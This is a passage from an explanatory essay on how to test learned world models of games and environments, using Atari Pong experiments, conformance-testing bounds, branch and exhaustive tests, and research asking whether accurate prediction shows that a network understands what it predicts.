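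*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* tests this directly. The researchers first trained five systems in the normal way. They then froze each finished world model, trained a new agent inside it from scratch by that system's own method, and had the new agent play 20 games of real Pong. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21:

| System | Original agent | New agent trained in the frozen model |
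|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the original agents won easily, but all five new ones lost on average, and STORM's got the lowest possible score every time. The researchers then repeated the experiment on all 26 games with every system except DIAMOND, which would have taken too much computing time. The new agent did worse than the original in 23 games with DreamerV3, 22 with TWISTER, 22 with Simulus and all 26 with STORM.

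The size of the loss varied widely. With TWISTER, the score in Boxing fell from 97.8 to −0.7, but in Crazy Climber it fell only from about 87,700 to 81,400. With Simulus, the new agent did better than the original in three games. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences for individual games may not mean much, but the overall pattern is too consistent to be explained by variation between runs.

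The researchers suggest that the world model mainly gives the agent extra practice close to what it is already doing, so the model never has to be reliable elsewhere. A new agent starts with random play and may take a different route, with no new recordings to correct the model. To test this, they froze the models at earlier stages and let the original agents continue training. The agents got worse with DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, and less so with TWISTER. They did not decline with Simulus and showed no steady trend with STORM. Continual correction therefore explains only part of the gap.

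The choice of player also affected which faults the researchers saw. When each system's own agent played inside its model, the pictures looked consistent. The vanishing balls and other obvious faults appeared when a separate program, trained on real Pong, played instead. A tester who watched only the original agents could easily have concluded that the models were sound.

Giving the ball extra weight in training made the models better for training agents. The researchers trained models with and without the extra weight on the same recordings, then trained new agents using only the pictures those models generated. The extra weight raised the agents' average scores in real Pong by 6 to 12 points for every system except STORM, which stayed at −21. DIAMOND's agents scored highest, improving from −9.6 to −1.0, but they still lost slightly more points than they won.

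## Searching for actions that expose a difference

A copy that has matched the original in every test so far could still go wrong on the next action. Lee and Yannakakis point out in *Conformance Testing* that for any test sequence, it is easy to construct a machine that passes but isn't equivalent to the original.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a box with one light and two buttons. For an hour, button 1 turns the light on and button 0 turns it off. A machine with two states would behave this way, but so would a larger machine that does something different only after four presses of button 1 in a row.

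### How long a difference can stay hidden

If two deterministic machines with n and m states are not equivalent, some sequence of at most n + m − 2 actions makes them give different outputs. A tester who knows n and m therefore doesn't need to try longer sequences. *Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) states this limit for machines that answer only yes or no, and notes that it can't be lowered because some pairs of machines need that many actions. The same argument covers machines that show a screen in every state. If the machines give an output only in response to an action, the tester can't compare their opening screens, and the limit is n + m − 1.

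The proof pools the states of both machines, then groups and splits them as in the earlier check on the bouncing-ball machines. There are at least two groups at the start, because otherwise every screen would be the same and no difference could appear. Each round of splitting compares states one action further ahead, and once a round splits nothing, no later round will. The pool can't have more groups than its n + m states, so at most n + m − 2 rounds can split a group. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves the same bound with a similar argument.

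For example, the counter version of the bouncing ball has six states. If a copy also has at most six, any difference must appear within ten actions. There are two actions, so the tester can check for a difference by trying all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of ten, starting each with the ball in cell 1.

Lee and Yannakakis describe a much shorter test for machines with a reliable reset. For each state and action, the tester resets the machine, moves it to that state, takes the action, and then takes further actions to identify the resulting state. In the ball game, one press of "go" identifies the state, because the screens before and after it form a different pair for each of the six states. The test takes 46 presses over 12 short runs, compared with 10,240 presses for the full search.

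This test works only if the copy has no more than six states. Suppose a copy removes the ball whenever the player presses "reverse" three times in a row. It needs extra states to count the presses. None of the 12 runs contains three reverses in a row, so the copy passes them all. A tester can allow for extra states, but according to Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, each one multiplies the length of the test by the number of possible actions, which is 18 for a full Atari joystick.

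For a console, the theorem's limit is too large to be useful in practice. The 1,024 bits of RAM alone allow 2¹⁰²⁴ states, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. If the copy has the same number of states, the limit is about 3.6 × 10³⁰⁸ actions. At 6,000 frames a second, an emulator running since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10²² frames. A game probably reaches only a small fraction of the possible states, but the tester doesn't know how many it reaches.

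The copy may have even more states. One that keeps four colour frames of 64 × 64 pixels stores 393,216 bits, and in principle it could respond differently to every combination of them. If the tester doesn't know an upper limit on the number of states in the copy, the theorem gives no limit on the length of the test. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) therefore assumes a known limit, because "a completely hidden structure cannot be effectively checked". It also assumes that the machine is deterministic. If the copy picks its frames at random, the tester has to repeat each sequence of actions many times.

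### A lock with five actions

A search can take a long time even on a very simple machine with few states, as Peled and colleagues show with the combination lock. Each correct action moves the lock one step forward, any wrong action sends it back, and nothing visible happens until the last correct action.

Suppose an Atari game contains a lock that opens only after a particular sequence of five actions, and the copy doesn't. With 18 possible actions at each step, there are 18⁵ = 1,889,568 possible sequences. A tester who skips even one might miss the sequence that opens the lock, so only trying them all can rule out such a lock.

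At 6,000 frames a second and four frames per action, an emulator can try every combination for a five-action lock in under two hours. If the lock might be in the copy instead, the tester has to run the search there, which takes about five and a half days at 20 actions a second. For a ten-action lock, the emulator would need about 750 years.

The search takes so long because the lock gives no sign of progress. If every correct action changed something on the screen, the tester could find the actions one at a time, in at most 18 × 5 = 90 tries. A tester who can read the original game's program can also look there for unusual conditions, including the combination of a lock.

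Once a tester has found the combination, rechecking it takes only five actions, so it makes sense to save every sequence that has exposed a fault and rerun it on each new version of the copy.

### What 3,000 successful rollouts show

When a full search is impossible, the tester can sample. Suppose the copy fails in a fraction p of rollouts. The chance of seeing no failure in N independent rollouts is

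(1 − p)ᴺ

If the failure rate p is about 0.001, the chance that all 3,000 rollouts succeed is 5%. So if all 3,000 do succeed, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the limit after N successes and no failures is about 3/N. One failure among the 3,000 would raise this limit to about 0.16%.

A test of 3,000 rollouts can easily miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in one rollout out of 10,000, the chance of missing it is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. The tester would need about 30,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

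If the rollouts are short, a failure rate of 0.1% can also mean frequent failures in longer play. An hour of play at 15 decisions a second contains 540 stretches of 100 steps. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of failure, about 42% of hours would contain at least one failure.

The calculation requires independent rollouts. If the tester cuts 3,000 clips from only 30 games, the clips from each game may all succeed or fail together. In that worst case, the test has only 30 independent results, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

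The result also applies only to the way the tester chose the actions. If the five-action lock opens whenever the right five actions occur in a row, random play opens it in about one 100-step rollout out of 20,000, so 3,000 rollouts would miss it about 86% of the time. A player who knows the combination opens it every time. The same copy therefore has a failure rate of 0.005% under random play and 100% with that player, and no number of random rollouts can put a limit on the failure rate with that player.

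### Where to look

Random sampling easily misses rare faults, so a tester should also search for them deliberately. Actions that the recorded players seldom took are a good place to start. In *WorldSimProbe*, Co, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on six neural world models of robots. They combined the starting scene from one task with the robot's movements from another, then ran the result in both the model and a conventional simulator. For one of the simulators, they sorted the tests into ten levels by how far the movements differed from those typical of the scene. All six models generally predicted movement less accurately as the difference grew. An Atari tester could similarly take actions recorded at one point in a game and replay them from another.

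Ordinary actions can hide such differences. Co and colleagues trained robot controllers on data generated by three of the models. The controllers' success rates ranged from 78% to 86% across the three models on standard movements, but were 53%, 34% and 21% on unfamiliar ones.

A tester can also make small changes to a successful sequence, because a copy may have learned that such sequences normally succeed. In a block-stacking task, Co and colleagues changed the robot's movements by larger and larger amounts. In the simulator, the task failed consistently once the change exceeded 0.05. One model continued to show success up to 0.374, and another up to 1.78, more than 35 times the true limit. In Pong, a tester could move the paddle a little further from the ball in each run and compare the distances at which the original and the copy first show a miss.

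Near misses can also reveal when a model predicts events that should not happen. Co and colleagues built scenes in which the robot never makes valid contact with an object, so the object should stay still. The models averaged 75 out of 100 when the scene merely contained an extra object, but 39 when the robot moved as if to grasp an object without the command needed for a grasp.

A tester could wait a long time for a rare event. To save time, the tester can run the emulator quickly until one occurs, then return to a state saved just before it. Someone still has to decide which events to look for. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives recorded steps a higher score if an object appears or disappears, if two objects start or stop touching, or if the game registers an event such as a lost life. It uses the score to choose examples for building a copy, but a tester could use the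 same score to choose starting points.

Leaving a place and returning tests whether the copy retains what is no longer on the screen. The player should first change something, for example by picking up an object, and then stay away for longer than the copy's memory lasts. GameNGen's memory lasts 3.2 seconds, so a two-second absence would be too easy a test. Luo and colleagues list persistent state among the less established abilities of learned game worlds.

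Long waits can reveal hidden timers and objects that drift when nobody touches them. The tester doesn't know how long to wait, so doubling the wait each time is efficient. Ten waits of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps take a total of 1,023 steps, and the longest lasts about 34 seconds. The tester should act after each wait, because an expired timer may affect only the response to the next action.

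Both people and programs should search for differences because, as Luo and colleagues note, human and automated playtesters can expose different defects. A program can try thousands of combinations, while a person may notice something odd that nobody thought to measure.

### Every action from one saved state

A branch test starts the original and the copy from the same state and compares the results of several alternative actions, not only the recorded one. ALE can save and restore the original game's state. For a neural copy, the tester has to save its recent frames and any other memory and restore them before each branch. If the copy picks frames at random, using the same random numbers in every branch makes it easier to see what the action changed.

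Trying each of the 18 actions from one state takes 18 runs, trying every sequence of two takes 324, and trying every sequence of three takes 5,832. Many of these runs would reveal nothing new, because different inputs in Pong usually lead to the same situation. The tester can run the sequences in the original game first and concentrate on states where they lead to different results. A few of the other states are worth keeping, because a copy can also be wrong by responding to an action that should have no effect.

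Dong and colleagues used branch tests on copies of four Atari games: Alien, Assault, Skiing and Montezuma's Revenge. A language model writes each copy as an ordinary Python program, working from recorded play and a description of the game. At each decision, the researchers held each candidate action for 8 frames (16 in Skiing) in both the program and the real emulator. A branch counted as correct only if the player ended up at exactly the same pixel position in both.

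They also tested PoE-World, an earlier method that combines many small programs and learns how much weight to give each, and a language model that predicted the result directly, without writing a program. The table gives the share of correct branches, averaged over five language models that chose the actions in the real game:

| Game | Mind-Studio | PoE-World | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
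| Assault | 91% | 36% | 7% |
| Alien | 34% | 28% | 2% |
| Skiing | 27% | 24% | 5% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 19% | 9% | 22% |

Small gaps in the table are hard to interpret because the three methods led to different choices and so to different situations. A separate comparison in Assault used the same recorded states for all the methods. The recorded actions alone did not distinguish Mind-Studio from PoE-World, since both were right 100% of the time. When Dong and colleagues tried every action from those states, Mind-Studio was still right every time, but PoE-World was right in only a third of the branches.

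An average over actions can also hide failures on particular actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, with one of the five language models choosing the actions, direct prediction was right 99% of the time for doing nothing and for pressing fire, but never for moving left or right. Mind-Studio was right about half the time for left and right, but never for fire. A tester should therefore report the result for each action separately.

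These scores cover only the player's position. Dong and colleagues chose it because it depends most directly on the action, and because they expect objects on fixed routes to be easier to predict. But a program could leave out an enemy or award the wrong points and still get a perfect score if it put the player in the right place. Each branch also holds a single action throughout, so the test doesn't cover combinations such as a jump followed by a turn. For each game, the researchers chose the number of frames at which the program's predictions were most accurate, which may make the results look better than they would at other lengths.

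### Checking every case

A tester can check everything in a small enough environment. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* for copies that a language model had written as programs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical description of an environment with hidden state.) In their environment Block, a gripper moves along three columns and stacks six numbered blocks into a tower. The player sees only the current column and the block in the gripper.

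Block has 105,840 reachable states and four actions, which makes 423,360 state–action pairs. For every pair, the researchers compared the program's next state, reward and observation with the true ones. They ran their method ten times, with three test games per run, and checked the program in use in each game.

In 63% of the games, the program was exactly right. The planner's average score in these games was 0.257, almost the same as the 0.259 it got using the true rules from the same starting positions. In the other 37%, the program was wrong somewhere and the planner scored 0.000. Harder starting positions don't explain the difference, since the planner scored 0.250 on those games using the true rules.

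All the faulty programs made the same mistake. In the real environment, a gripper that tries to move past the end of the row stays where it is, but in these programs it reappeared at the other end. This affected 70,560 pairs, or one in six. The planner then relied on a shortcut that didn't exist, and 38% of its moves had no effect, compared with 6% for the exact programs.

The recordings could not reveal the mistake because they came from a solver that never wasted a move. In 780 steps it never pushed the gripper against the end of the row, so both versions of the rule fitted the recordings equally well. A branch test at the end of the row could have exposed the difference with one action, as long as the columns at the two ends looked different.

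A wrong program doesn't always lower the score, though. In Lava, another of their environments, the player must cross a room without stepping into lava. Stepping into lava ends the real game, but some programs treated lava as a wall. A planner avoids lava under either rule. Five of the ten runs ended with an inexact program. These programs scored 0.457 on average, compared with 0.514 for the exact ones, and one of them did better than three of the five exact ones. A tester who looked only at scores would probably have missed the fault, although one deliberate step into the lava would have revealed it.

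Testers can rarely check a neural copy exhaustively, mainly because they usually can't set it to a chosen state, such as "gripper in the left column, holding block 3". Speed matters less, since 423,360 predictions would take only about six hours even at 20 a second. The programs for Block describe a state in the same terms as the real environment, so the researchers could set both to any state and compare the results. With a neural copy, testers have to reach the state through a history of observations and actions, and two histories that lead to the same state in the original may leave the copy with different memories. They would therefore have to check histories instead of states. Even the bouncing ball, with only 12 state–action pairs, has 1,024 histories of ten actions.

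A fault in a program also tends to follow a pattern. All 70,560 wrong pairs in Block came from one mistaken rule, so a tester who found any of them could read the code and work out the rest. A neural copy has no written rule for the end of the row, so it might stop the gripper correctly with one arrangement of blocks and move it to the other end with another. A correct result for the first arrangement is therefore much weaker evidence about the second than it would be in a program.

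## What accurate prediction shows about understanding

When a network predicts a game accurately, it is tempting to conclude that it understands the game. Whether the evidence supports this depends on which of three claims someone is making:

- the copy matches the original on the actions that testers have tried;
- it would match the original on every possible sequence of actions;
- it would adapt correctly if the rules of the game changed.

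A prediction test can directly establish that an emulator matches the game on the tested actions. Functional equivalence means matching on every action, and outside very small environments testers can only gather evidence for it. Equivalence concerns only the game as it is, so it doesn't show whether an emulator could adapt to new rules. The bouncing-ball machines made identical predictions, but adding a fifth cell was easier in one than in another. A Pong cartridge can't adapt to new rules, so a perfect copy doesn't need to. Still, most people would expect someone who understands Pong to cope if one of the walls moved.

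### The case for prediction

To predict correctly, a copy of a game must distinguish between histories that lead to different futures. So if it predicts correctly over long rollouts, for whatever actions a player chooses and in situations missing from its training data, it must be tracking hidden state such as the ball's direction.

To predict the game accurately without tracking its state, a machine would have to memorise every history, which is infeasible. Ten seconds of Pong contain 150 decisions with six options each, or about 5 × 10¹¹⁶ sequences of actions, while DIAMOND's network for Atari has about 4 million weights. A much smaller table would be enough if all histories with the same future shared one entry. But to find the right entry, the machine would have to work out which histories share a future, which amounts to tracking the game's state.

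*Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) defines knowledge as capturing useful regularities of the environment in a way that allows accurate prediction of what actions will lead to, even with incomplete information. An agent should also be able to check its knowledge by acting. Human knowledge fits this description, since people get by with approximations that leave out nearly everything about the world. The predictions have to carry over to new situations, so accuracy on old recordings is not enough.

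### A machine that only looks things up

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would behave intelligently without being intelligent. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to a fixed length. The machine looks up the conversation so far in this list and gives the reply that comes next. It could talk as well as a person, but Block argued that all the intelligence in its replies would belong to its programmers.

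A similar machine could emulate Pong from a table that pairs every sequence of actions in a ten-minute game with the screen that follows. It would pass any prediction test of up to ten minutes, but few people would say that it understood Pong.

Nobody could build Block's machine for Pong. Ten minutes of play contain 9,000 decisions, so the table would need about 10⁷⁰⁰³ entries. But Block's argument doesn't depend on anyone building the machine, because if intelligence consisted only in behaving well, the machine would be intelligent however impractical it was. The example is a good reason not to define understanding as accurate prediction. Accurate prediction can still be evidence of understanding, because any machine that people can build must do something other than look up complete histories.

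A network that predicts the game accurately need not have learned a single coherent model of it. It could rely on a patchwork of rules, each of which works in familiar situations and fails elsewhere. Ruling out a complete lookup table doesn't rule out a patchwork, so the patchwork has to be tested for.

### Causes, explanations and useless predictions

Another objection is that understanding means grasping causes or explanations. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. But his ellipses didn't explain why planets move that way, and were of no use for other problems. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to much else.

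A defender of prediction can answer that knowing causes helps a system predict. A copy of Pong predicts what will happen if the player presses "left" and what will happen if they press "right", and the difference between the two predictions is the effect of the player's choice. Much of Newton's advantage over Kepler was that his theory correctly predicted more things. If an explanation made no difference to any prediction, it is hard to see how anyone could test whether a system had understood it.

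This answer works only for causes that a player can control. No joystick movement removes a wall, so even a perfect copy of Pong might not correctly predict what would happen without one, though someone who understands why the ball bounces could probably work it out.

Accurate predictions can also be useless. Some agents' knowledge consists of many separate predictions, each an estimate of how much of some signal is still to come. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) examines how to judge the quality of such a prediction as knowledge. In *What's a good prediction?* (2020), Kearney, Koop and Pilarski use a thought experiment and an example in Minecraft to argue that accuracy is a misleading measure of that quality.

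The problem is easy to reproduce in Pong. Suppose a player loses a point on one step in 200. A program that always predicts "no point lost on the next step" is right 99.5% of the time, but it doesn't help the player decide where to move the paddle. Kearney and colleagues recommend examining how the agent learns, particularly whether the features behind a prediction are relevant to that prediction. The relevant features for predicting a lost point include the ball's position but not the background colour.

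Their argument is strongest against single predictions and averages. A copy that correctly predicted the result of every possible paddle movement would contain the information the player needs, but the player would still have to search through the possibilities to find it.

### Taxi routes and an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues looked for a patchwork of this kind in 2024, using taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented the street network as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, and wrote each route as its origin and destination followed by a list of compass directions. They then trained three transformers to predict the next turn, one on shortest paths between real pick-up and drop-off points, one on paths that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks.

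All three networks seemed to have learned the city's layout. Their top prediction for the next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of start and end points that were not in its training data.

However, legal next turns are weak evidence that a network has recovered the map. In the Connect-4 variant where players fill every column, a program that picks columns at random and ignores the board nearly always makes a legal move if the columns are tall enough. With 1,000 rows, its moves are legal on more than 99% of boards. A network's next-turn predictions can be almost always right even if it has recovered very little of the map, although predictions that were exactly right after every route would mean it had recovered all of it.

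Vafa and colleagues therefore devised two measures based on the Myhill–Nerode classes of histories. Both count a continuation as allowed if the network gives every turn in it a probability of at least 1%.

The compression measure compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. The pair scores 1 if the network allows the same continuations after both routes, and 0 if it allows a continuation after the first route but not after the second.

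The distinction measure is based on pairs of routes that lead to different situations, and on the shortest continuations that are legal in one situation but not in the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's predicted differences that are real.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
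|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A network trained only on shortest paths would tend to give less than 1% probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so the low distinction scores may partly reflect the routes it learned to predict. This doesn't explain the compression score of the random-walk network, which was trained on routes with all sorts of legal turns. In half the cases, it still predicted different legal continuations depending on how the taxi had reached the same place.

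Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Even for the random-walk network, the map had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. Random errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added them to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

They saw the consequences when they forced the networks to take detours. At each step, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. Detours on 1% of turns cut the shortest-path network's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and detours on 10% of turns cut it to 6%. About half of the random-walk network's routes were valid even with detours on 75% of turns.

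The detour test exposes a failure to match the original on unusual actions, as a branch test can in a game. It doesn't show how a network would adapt to new rules, because a detour doesn't change the street map. The networks' results depended heavily on the training data. In the board game Othello, a network trained on artificial games did well on both measures and almost always played legal games even after forced moves. One trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as moves were forced. Training a network to predict can therefore produce a fairly coherent model if the recordings are varied enough.

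### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits had learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

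The researchers then trained the network further to output the force on each planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its answers for the other points were poor. They repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's answers. Each of five samples of systems gave a different formula, and all five formulas were wrong. One of them, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), didn't include distance.

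The task was feasible, since the same search found the correct law in all five samples when the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. The rules of the simulated world stayed the same, and only the question changed. The network's excellent predictions of position evidently didn't supply what it needed to answer a closely related question.

Vafa and colleagues call their general method an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate from limited data in some ways rather than others. They invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, and train a separate copy of the network on each. If the network learns new tasks in terms of the true state, each copy should make the same prediction for two histories that lead to the same state.

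Their Othello networks did not fully do this, although their preferred moves were legal more than 99% of the time. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. When trained further to reconstruct the board, they often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal moves right. This makes sense for a network trained to predict one move at a time.

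Learning to predict moves still taught the network something about the board, though not everything, and this helped with new questions. When the question was whether black or white had more pieces, a transformer already trained on moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to the training method. The 2025 network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate codes, and at the start of training nothing indicated that neighbouring codes meant neighbouring places. Even after training, its codes gave a map of space too rough for working out distances well. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead, and added noise to past positions during training, as GameNGen's makers did with past frames.

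They then varied how many past positions the network received. Over a short time step Δt, a planet moves approximately like this:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that receives only two positions has to calculate the acceleration, which gravity determines. Liu and colleagues could read the force from such a network's internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When the network received 100 positions, this fell to about 0.9, but they could now read the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. With the longer memory, the network worked less like Newton, who calculated motion from forces, and more like Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses.

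The Kepler-like network also predicted more accurately, probably because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Someone choosing between the two networks by prediction error would have picked the one that represented the force less well. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for understanding.

They also suspect that the Newton-like network would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this. It might not always do so, because the strength of gravity was the same in all their simulations. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, both networks would go wrong. Changing one number would fix the problem in a program that calculates forces, but a network that represents forces may or may not be as easy to correct.

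### Exploring a game and noticing a change

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-phase test called WorldTest. The player first explores an environment freely, with no score to maximise, and can restart it at any time. The player then faces a task in a modified version of that environment. The result depends only on what the player does, so both people and programs can take the test.

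Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this to 43 small grid-based games, some of which resemble Atari games. Each game comes with three tasks:

- **Masked-frame prediction:** the player watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection:** one of the rules changes during play, and the player has to report when. A late answer gets partial credit, and an answer before the change gets none.
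- **Planning:** the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

The rules change only in change detection, where the player has to notice the change but doesn't have to master the new game. An accurate predictive model should be good at this, because an observation that is very unlikely under the old rules is a sign that the rules have changed.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People did better on all three tasks and in every game, but the comparison favours them. The human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, which the researchers chose to represent an engaged person, while each model had one attempt. People also saw a moving picture, while the models received the grid as text. All five models are more than a year old, so the size of the gap doesn't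 describe current systems.

People and models also explored differently. Restarting and waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's actions, but the two combined made up no more than 7% of any model's actions, and Claude never restarted in 31 of the 43 games. After a restart, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would to check a result. Some models identified observations that contradicted the rules they had worked out but kept using those rules. A system that predicts well from the data it has can therefore still do badly because it explored poorly or failed to revise its beliefs.

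### Looking inside the network

The most common way to look for hidden variables inside a network is to train a probe, like the one that read car and ball positions from MIRA's internal activity. A successful probe is good evidence that the information is present, but much weaker evidence that the network uses it properly.

A probe could read the current intersection from the random-walk taxi network's activity 99% of the time, yet the network often made different predictions for two routes to the same place. Probe results can also depend on how the researcher describes the variable. Vafa and colleagues note that in Othello, probes gave different results depending on whether they looked for black and white pieces or for the current player's and the opponent's pieces. The two descriptions contain the same information once the turn is known.

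A probe for the current state also doesn't test whether the network moves correctly from one state to the next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, address this for models that predict an internal state instead of a picture, such as MuZero. They call such a model faithful if it meets two conditions. First, predicting the next internal state must give the same result as taking the action in the real environment and encoding the resulting observation. Second, the internal state must preserve everything about the environment's true state.

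They test the first condition with latent rollout consistency, or LRC:

LRC(H) = R²(internal state from the real observations up to step H, internal state predicted H steps ahead)

A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon H. A useless model could score well too if its internal state carried little information, so the researchers also use probes to check that the state still contains positions and velocities.

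The condition on the true state is stricter than functional equivalence. For example, the counter version of the bouncing ball doesn't record which way the ball faces at a wall. If the environment's true state includes that direction, the counter version isn't faithful, even though it correctly predicts everything a player could observe.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 on three simple simulated control tasks. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without redrawing the screen. In one of the tasks, CartPole, the player has to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. A version of TD-MPC2 that received a single image and the true velocities at the start earned a reward of 865, almost as much as the 878 earned by a version that received the full physical state. But the first version's LRC after 30 steps was only 5%, compared with 83% for the second.

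A system can earn high reward despite poor predictions because its other parts make up for them. When TD-MPC2 planned with its predictions alone, without the parts that estimate value and choose actions, the versions trained on images did far worse in CartPole and in a similar pendulum task. LeWorldModel predicted well but earned little reward. With the same image and velocities, its LRC after 30 steps was 94%, but its reward was only 195 because 30 steps cover less than a second and swinging the pole up takes longer.

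Velocity was the main information missing from the models trained on images, just as a single Pong screen doesn't show the ball's speed or direction. Probes recovered positions quite accurately, but velocities less so. In an artificial test, the researchers gave a model perfect information about the present and made only its predictions noisy. The probes detected no problem, but the reward fell.

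These tasks are deterministic and much simpler than most games, and the definition doesn't cover learned emulators that produce video. But the results show that a system can succeed at a task without making accurate predictions internally.

### What a capable agent must have learned

That counterexample involves success at one task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, whatever its internal design.

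Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed rules. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and it doesn't randomise its choices. A goal can have up to n stages that the agent must complete in order. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An experimenter who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

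√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often enemies enter from the left. The agent can press "fire" first, which succeeds if at most k of the next 20 enemies enter from the left, or "up" first, which succeeds if more than k do. The agent can't influence the enemies, so its first key press shows which result it treats as more likely. If its choice switches at about k = 10 as the experimenter varies k, the estimate is 10/20, or 50%.

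For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 with 51-stage goals and 0.011 with 5,001-stage goals. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the error limit with 51-stage goals is about 0.007, larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable and still have learned nothing about some rare events.

The theorem holds only if the goals have several stages. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is only good at reaching goals on its next step. An agent that has only learned to win at Pong doesn't meet the conditions either, because it pursues one goal. Even when the theorem applies, it shows that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows it in any deeper sense.

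Cifuentes extended the result in 2026 to agents that randomise and to environments with hidden state, as long as δ is below 1/2. At 1/2, an agent could choose between the two bets at random and reveal nothing. He also showed that testing only goals with two alternatives is enough, which makes the required set of goals much smaller.

The extension to hidden state holds even if the agent sees the same blank screen in every state, because the goals refer to the true states. An agent that does well at such goals must have learned how likely the hidden events are, even if it can't tell when they happen. Cifuentes points out that the result need not hold if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. With a blank screen, every such goal is either trivial or impossible, so the agent can do as well as possible without learning anything. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a player who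 receives only a game's screens, and pursues goals those screens can confirm, knows anything about what the screens don't show.

None of this guarantees that an agent could adapt to new rules. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work on changing environments, and conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same one. Suppose a light and a sound in a game always come on in the same step. Either could trigger the other. Each action leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities either way, so an agent can predict the game perfectly and reach every goal without learning which is the cause. If someone then disconnects the light, the sound will still come on unless the light was triggering it, so the agent needs to know the cause to predict the sound.
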